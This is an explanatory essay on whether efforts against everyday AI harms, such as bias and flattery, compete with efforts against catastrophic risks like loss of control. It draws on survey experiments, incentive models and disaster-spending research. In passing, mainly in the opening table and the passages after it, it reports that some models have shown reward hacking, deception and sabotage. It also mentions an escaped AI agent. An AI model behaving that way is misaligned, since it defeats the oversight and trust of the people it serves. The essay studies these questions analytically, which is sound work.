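| **Flattery** | Plausible | Unsupported |
| **Reward hacking** | Shown for deception and sabotage, but not in every model | Plausible |
| **Misuse filters that miss cases** | Unsupported | Plausible |

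Flattery and loss of control could share a cause. A model that tells users what they want to hear may have learned to please whoever is judging it, which is close to reward-seeking. But a model could also flatter people simply because its training examples were too polite, in which case fixing the flattery would do little to prevent other failures.

It is harder to tell whether bias shares a cause with severe failures. Some of the misaligned models in the experiments by Dubiński and colleagues gave sexist answers, so the two can share a cause. But most biased hiring tools are biased for more ordinary reasons, such as records of unfair past decisions. Correcting those records is worth doing for the applicants' sake, whether or not it also prevents a catastrophe.

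Reward hacking might contribute to misuse if a model answered a dangerous request because the answer was likely to score well. Whether minor and severe filter failures share a cause depends on how a company builds its filters. If one program screens every request, a gap that lets through a request for a stink bomb recipe might also let through a much more dangerous one, so each minor failure would be a useful warning. If the company has a separate filter for biological weapons, failures of the ordinary filter reveal little about it.

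Some everyday improvements could even make misuse worse. A model that makes fewer mistakes about chemistry is more useful both to students and to anyone who gets past its filters.

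## Does work on one kind of harm take effort from the other?

Repairing flawed graders may reduce both everyday and severe AI failures, but many safety projects mainly help with one or the other. A specialist who spends a month on unfair loan decisions can't spend that month on loss of control. Crowding out happens when effort or attention given to one kind of harm reduces what the other kind gets.

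In the budget model, spending on one kind of harm always takes money from the other because the regulator's $100 million is fixed, but real budgets can grow. After a frightening report on AI and biological weapons, a legislature might double a regulator's funding, and some of the new money could go to loan decisions. Competition is likely to be strongest for resources that grow slowly. A company can raise a budget within a year, but it may wait longer for computing power, and longer still for researchers with rare skills. A legislature has about the same number of sitting days however many AI problems it faces, and a chief executive's working hours are also limited.

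### The dispute over distraction

In May 2023, leading AI scientists and executives signed a statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The following month, the Nature editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* argued that the idea of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race to build one, which brings AI companies investment and weakens the case for regulating them. It also argued that talk of extinction lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate.

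Alex Hanna, a researcher on the labour behind AI systems, and the linguist Emily Bender made a similar case in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They listed wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and wage theft by management software. They argued that the poor research companies publish about imaginary dangers distracts regulators from these harms. Bender repeated the argument in May 2026, when she told the BBC that the companies' warnings were "part of this pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power", according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026).

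People who worry most about ruin may fear that work on frequent harms will take effort from preventing disasters. Wrong answers lose customers, data leaks break the law, and a bereaved family can sue. These problems come with deadlines and named victims. Nobody can sue over a disaster that hasn't happened, so a manager can always put off work on preventing it.

In *Nature and the Machines*, Price and Connelly (2023) responded to the editorial by arguing that people can worry about two things at once. They added that the harms may be connected. For example, if addictive algorithms are worsening a mental health crisis, society will be less able to deal with every other threat. People can worry about both kinds of harm, but a safety team still has to divide its limited working time between them.

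Swoboda and colleagues set out the distraction argument in formal steps and found it largely unsupported. They think the success of ChatGPT explains both the fear and the investment in generative AI, which rose nearly eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion. They also point out that in 2024 California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk, the opposite of what one would expect if the argument were right. They accept that some trade-offs are real. For example, someone concerned with present harm might prioritize cleaning biased and toxic text out of training data, which might look useless to someone concerned with extinction.

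One of the seven authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks, but readers can check the examples. A bigger weakness is that a list of laws shows only what legislators did. They might have passed more or fewer laws on everyday harm if nobody had mentioned extinction.

### What headlines do to people's concerns

The best direct test of the distraction argument is in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), which reports three survey experiments run between February and June 2024. The experiments had 10,800 participants, most of them American and 1,500 of them British.

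One group read five headlines and opening passages about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the style consistent across groups. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how significant each would be if it happened.

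The table shows how the headlines about existential risk changed people's ratings of *immediate* harms. The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted it because they ran many tests. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

| Rating of immediate harms | First test | Repeat in study 3 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 (p below 0.01), study 1 | +0.12 (p = 0.22) |
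| Likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 (p = 0.37), study 2 | +0.07 (p = 0.71) |
| Impact if they happened (1 to 10) | −0.42 (p = 0.051), study 2 | +0.11 (p = 0.67) |

The fall of 0.42 in perceived impact is the only sign of distraction. It narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, so the p-value alone is a poor reason to dismiss it. Study 3 provides a better reason. It had 4,800 participants, compared with 3,000 in study 2, and its result for impact is compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 to a rise of about 0.4, so a fall of 0.42 is unlikely. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that they found no consistent evidence of distraction. In every group in study 3, people rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

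The experiments measured opinions just after people had read a few headlines, so they can't show how years of such headlines would affect a regulator's budget. They also don't settle the opposite fear, that attention to immediate harms makes people less concerned about extinction. One group read about immediate harms, but the article doesn't report a test of this effect. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, treats the results as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

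### Is there a finite pool of worry?

Psychologists have a more general version of the distraction argument, the "finite pool of worry" hypothesis. It holds that people have limited emotional resources, so worrying more about one threat makes them worry less about others. Some researchers used it to explain why concern about climate change fell during the 2008 recession. The COVID-19 pandemic allowed a much larger test because it was a new threat that suddenly appeared everywhere.

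Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020. On three of four measures, people thought climate change was just as serious during the pandemic as before it. The fourth, its seriousness for "you and your family", fell by 0.1 on a five-point scale. When asked which was the bigger threat to the world's future, 55% chose climate change and 33% chose COVID-19. Yet the share of British tweets containing the word "climate" fell by more than half, from 0.145% to 0.064%.

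Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, also found that as attention to the pandemic rose in the United States, Italy and China, attention to climate change fell but worry about it did not. They suggest that people may have a finite pool of attention rather than worry.

*Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review of young people's mental health, calls the evidence mixed and cites some studies in which worry about climate change did fall during the pandemic or during wars. *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* describes a rival hypothesis, that worry about one risk spreads to others. Evensen and colleagues note that big climate protests and wildfires took place between their two surveys and might have cancelled out an effect of the pandemic.

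Opinion surveys are a poor way to detect crowding out if people's attention is limited but their capacity for worry is not. An official could be as worried about unfair loan decisions as ever and still spend all of next month on an escaped AI agent.

### Why organisations neglect what they can't measure

The economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explain how a sensible reward can draw effort away from important work. For example, teachers paid according to test scores may teach the basic skills tested and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

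In a simple version of the model, an employee spends effort t₁ on one task and t₂ on another, and earns a bonus of α₁ or α₂ for each unit. The personal cost of working, C, depends only on the total. The employee therefore maximises

α₁t₁ + α₂t₂ − C(t₁ + t₂)

Moving one unit of effort from the second task to the first adds nothing to the cost and earns α₁ − α₂ more. If α₁ is even slightly higher, all the effort goes to the first task. An employer who wants both done must make the bonuses equal. But if nobody can measure the second task, its bonus has to be zero, so the bonus for the first must be zero too. The best contract can then be a fixed wage, even though the employer could easily measure the first task. (This assumes that people do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus.)

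An AI company can count complaints, wrong answers and overdue legal filings, but not the catastrophes its researchers prevented. The model implies that if the company promotes engineers for reducing complaints, work on loss of control will suffer, even if every manager thinks that work is important. A bonus for each year without a catastrophe wouldn't help, because staff would earn it almost every year whatever they did.

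The model implies that a company will neglect whichever harm is hard to measure, which is not always the rare one. A company can count how many dangerous biology questions its model refuses, but it may not know how many people its hiring program wrongly rejected, because those people never found out that the rejection was wrong. In that company, the incentive could favour work on severe risks and take effort from work on bias.

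### What voters reward

Politicians may face a similar incentive. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared federal disaster spending with votes in American counties at the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They compared each county with itself over time, rather than with richer or more loyal counties, and adjusted for national swings. The president's party gained votes where the government had spent more on disaster relief, but spending on preparedness, such as flood control, had no effect on the vote.

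Healy and Malhotra estimate that $1 spent on disaster preparedness prevented about $15 of future damage, more than $7 of it within a single election cycle. Yet from 1985 to 2004 the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and only $195 million on preparedness, or 6% of the total.

One reason they suggest is that relief often arrives as a payment to a particular person, who knows where it came from. Another is that a flood barrier may not prevent a flood until years after the politician who funded it has left office, and even then people can't see the damage it prevented.

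The same data contain an example of crowding out. Spending on preparedness for natural disasters fell from $1.59 a person in the three years before the 2000 election to $0.53 before the 2004 election. Healy and Malhotra think the government's new focus on terrorism explains the fall. That spending fell even though total preparedness spending, including grants to firefighters, rose to $3.55 a person. Most of those grants were related to terrorism, although some of the firefighters' new equipment could also help in a flood.

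Later research suggests more voter support for prevention. Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026) reports on surveys and referendums in which Americans supported it. It also cites a 2023 study in which voters divided $100 million, with a median of 48% going to preparedness. According to the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, legislators typically think the public cares more about relief. The earlier and later findings could both be true. People may favour preparedness when asked about it, but forget it at an election because nothing has reminded them. Legislators who expect no reward for preparedness would then spend too little on it, even though their voters want it.

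The comparison with AI is imperfect. Societies can recover from floods and hurricanes, and the choice there was between acting before a disaster and acting after it, whereas work on everyday AI failures also includes prevention. But the incentive to prevent ruin could be even weaker with AI, because voters see floods regularly and are reminded that barriers matter.

### What would show crowding out in AI?

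A falling share of effort does not prove that one kind of work has crowded out the other. If a company has ten people working on everyday harm and ten on ruinous harm, then hires 20 more for everyday harm, the share working on ruinous harm falls from 50% to 25% although nobody has moved. A rising total does not settle the question either, as the terrorism example shows. Researchers would need to know what the company would have done without the extra work on everyday harm.

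Researchers could get closer to an answer by studying a sudden shock. Suppose two similar companies each spend 1,000 staff hours a week on preventing loss of control, and families then sue one of them over its chatbot. A year later, the sued company spends 800 hours and the other spends 1,100. If their hours would otherwise have changed by the same amount, the lawsuit reduced that work by 300 hours a week. To test for the opposite effect, researchers could check whether a regulator opened fewer discrimination cases after a frightening report about extinction, compared with a regulator that had no duties on extreme risk.

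Both tests need years of consistent records showing how many hours or how much computing power went to each type of harm. Published staff counts combine all safety work, and the disputed reorganisation at OpenAI involved no known job losses, so neither can show whether work on one kind of harm takes effort from the other. The British institute's decision to drop bias from its remit is consistent with the critics' fear, but ministers chose that change openly.

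### Work that serves both

Some writers think the two kinds of work mostly don't have to compete. Brauner and Chan argue in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (*Time*, August 2023) that dealing with AI's current problems could help prevent extinction. According to an essay in *Noema*, an AI system could help cause millions of deaths without being superintelligent, for example if someone built a flawed one into nuclear weapons. On this view, making ordinary systems reliable also helps prevent disaster.

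A stronger version of the argument is that ruin from AI would require human failings such as carelessness or greed, which society has reason to correct anyway, so extinction needs little separate work. Swoboda and colleagues reply that people may have to study the extreme scenarios to learn which failings matter most. Several research groups could also each act responsibly and still create a danger together. Some experiments on reward hacking have found causes common to both kinds of harm, but the overlap is far from complete.

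Auditing for both kinds of harm together can also save money. Suppose it costs $2 million to give auditors secure access to a company's models and records, and $1 million to run each set of tests. Separate audits for discrimination and for unauthorised actions would cost $6 million. One audit covering both would cost $4 million, and the $2 million saved would pay for two more sets of tests. The saving would shrink if the two sets of tests needed different records.

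Incident reporting also looks like work that could serve both kinds of harm, since one office could receive every kind of report. But in a shared queue, reports of minor harms can crowd out reports of severe ones. Suppose an office gets 10,000 reports a year, ten of which point to a severe danger, and has time to read 8,000. If it reads them in order of arrival, it will miss about two of the ten. Ranking the reports by how bad each incident could have been would reduce that risk.

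The broadest proposal for shared work is societal resilience. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, want a varied set of defences, of which aligning AI models is only one. They call resilience the most neglected of these defences and want it to become central. They expect capable models to remain widely available, so they think society can't rely on every model being aligned or on keeping dangerous ones out of the wrong hands. They also expect people and organisations to change more slowly than the technology, which would leave time to adapt.

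Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) write in *Load-Bearing* that AI is becoming integral to American critical infrastructure faster than operators can protect against the risks. A power company that can run its network without AI is safer from both an ordinary software fault and a hostile agent. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) applies the same idea to the risk of losing control to AI decision-makers, and proposes a three-step cycle of adaptation that society would get better at with practice.

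Resilience helps most with harms that society can recover from. It can reduce the risk of ruin by stopping a severe failure from spreading, or by keeping small losses from gradually weakening society. It would do much less against a system that people could no longer stop. People who expect that kind of danger soon will also doubt that there is time to reform hospitals and power companies first. Kapoor and colleagues reject that forecast, so the disagreement over resilience is partly about how soon such danger will arrive, if it does.

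### Protecting one kind of work from the other

Where the two kinds of work compete for money, a company could reserve part of its budget for preventing ruin. In the earlier model, with an initial expected loss of $1 billion from each kind of harm and no spillover, the best split of $100 million was $42 million for minor harms and $58 million for ruinous ones. If managers kept moving money to urgent complaints until the split was 70/30, the total expected loss would be 33% higher than at the best split. Reserving half the budget for preventing ruin would have limited the increase to at most 3%.

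But if the initial expected loss from ruin were only $100 million, the best split would be 75/25, and the same rule would raise the total expected loss by 41%. A minimum for everyday work could likewise raise the total if the expected loss from ruin were large enough. Managers can also get around either rule by relabelling work, for example by counting training a chatbot to be polite as alignment research. Someone outside the team would therefore have to check how the money was spent.

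A separate reporting line protects people's judgement as well as their time. Price and Connelly recall that on the night before the *Challenger* shuttle disaster, engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the booster rockets, argued for hours that it was too cold to launch. Their managers at first recommended a delay, but overruled the engineers after NASA officials objected. An engineer who could have appealed to someone with no responsibility for the schedule might have stopped the launch.

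That person would have needed the power to stop it, since NASA already had procedures for hearing such warnings. Giving safety staff that power means accepting some needless delays. Price and Connelly also warn that other parts of an organisation may resent the attention a safety team gets. A safety team that reports separately may hear less about the product engineers' work, and so find problems later.

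A third remedy from Holmstrom and Milgrom is to put easily measured tasks in one job and hard-to-measure tasks in another. The company can then reward the first employee for results and pay the second a fixed wage. In an AI company, one team could have targets for reducing wrong answers while another studied loss of control and had no targets. The second team would be harder to hold to account, and a manager looking for savings could easily mistake slow research for idleness.

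Assigning the two kinds of harm to separate teams also makes it harder to work on problems that involve both. An engineer whose target is to reduce wrong answers has little reason to spend a week on a strange failure that affected one user, even if it is the first sign of something dangerous. The company could require the two teams to review such cases together, but those meetings would take time from both.
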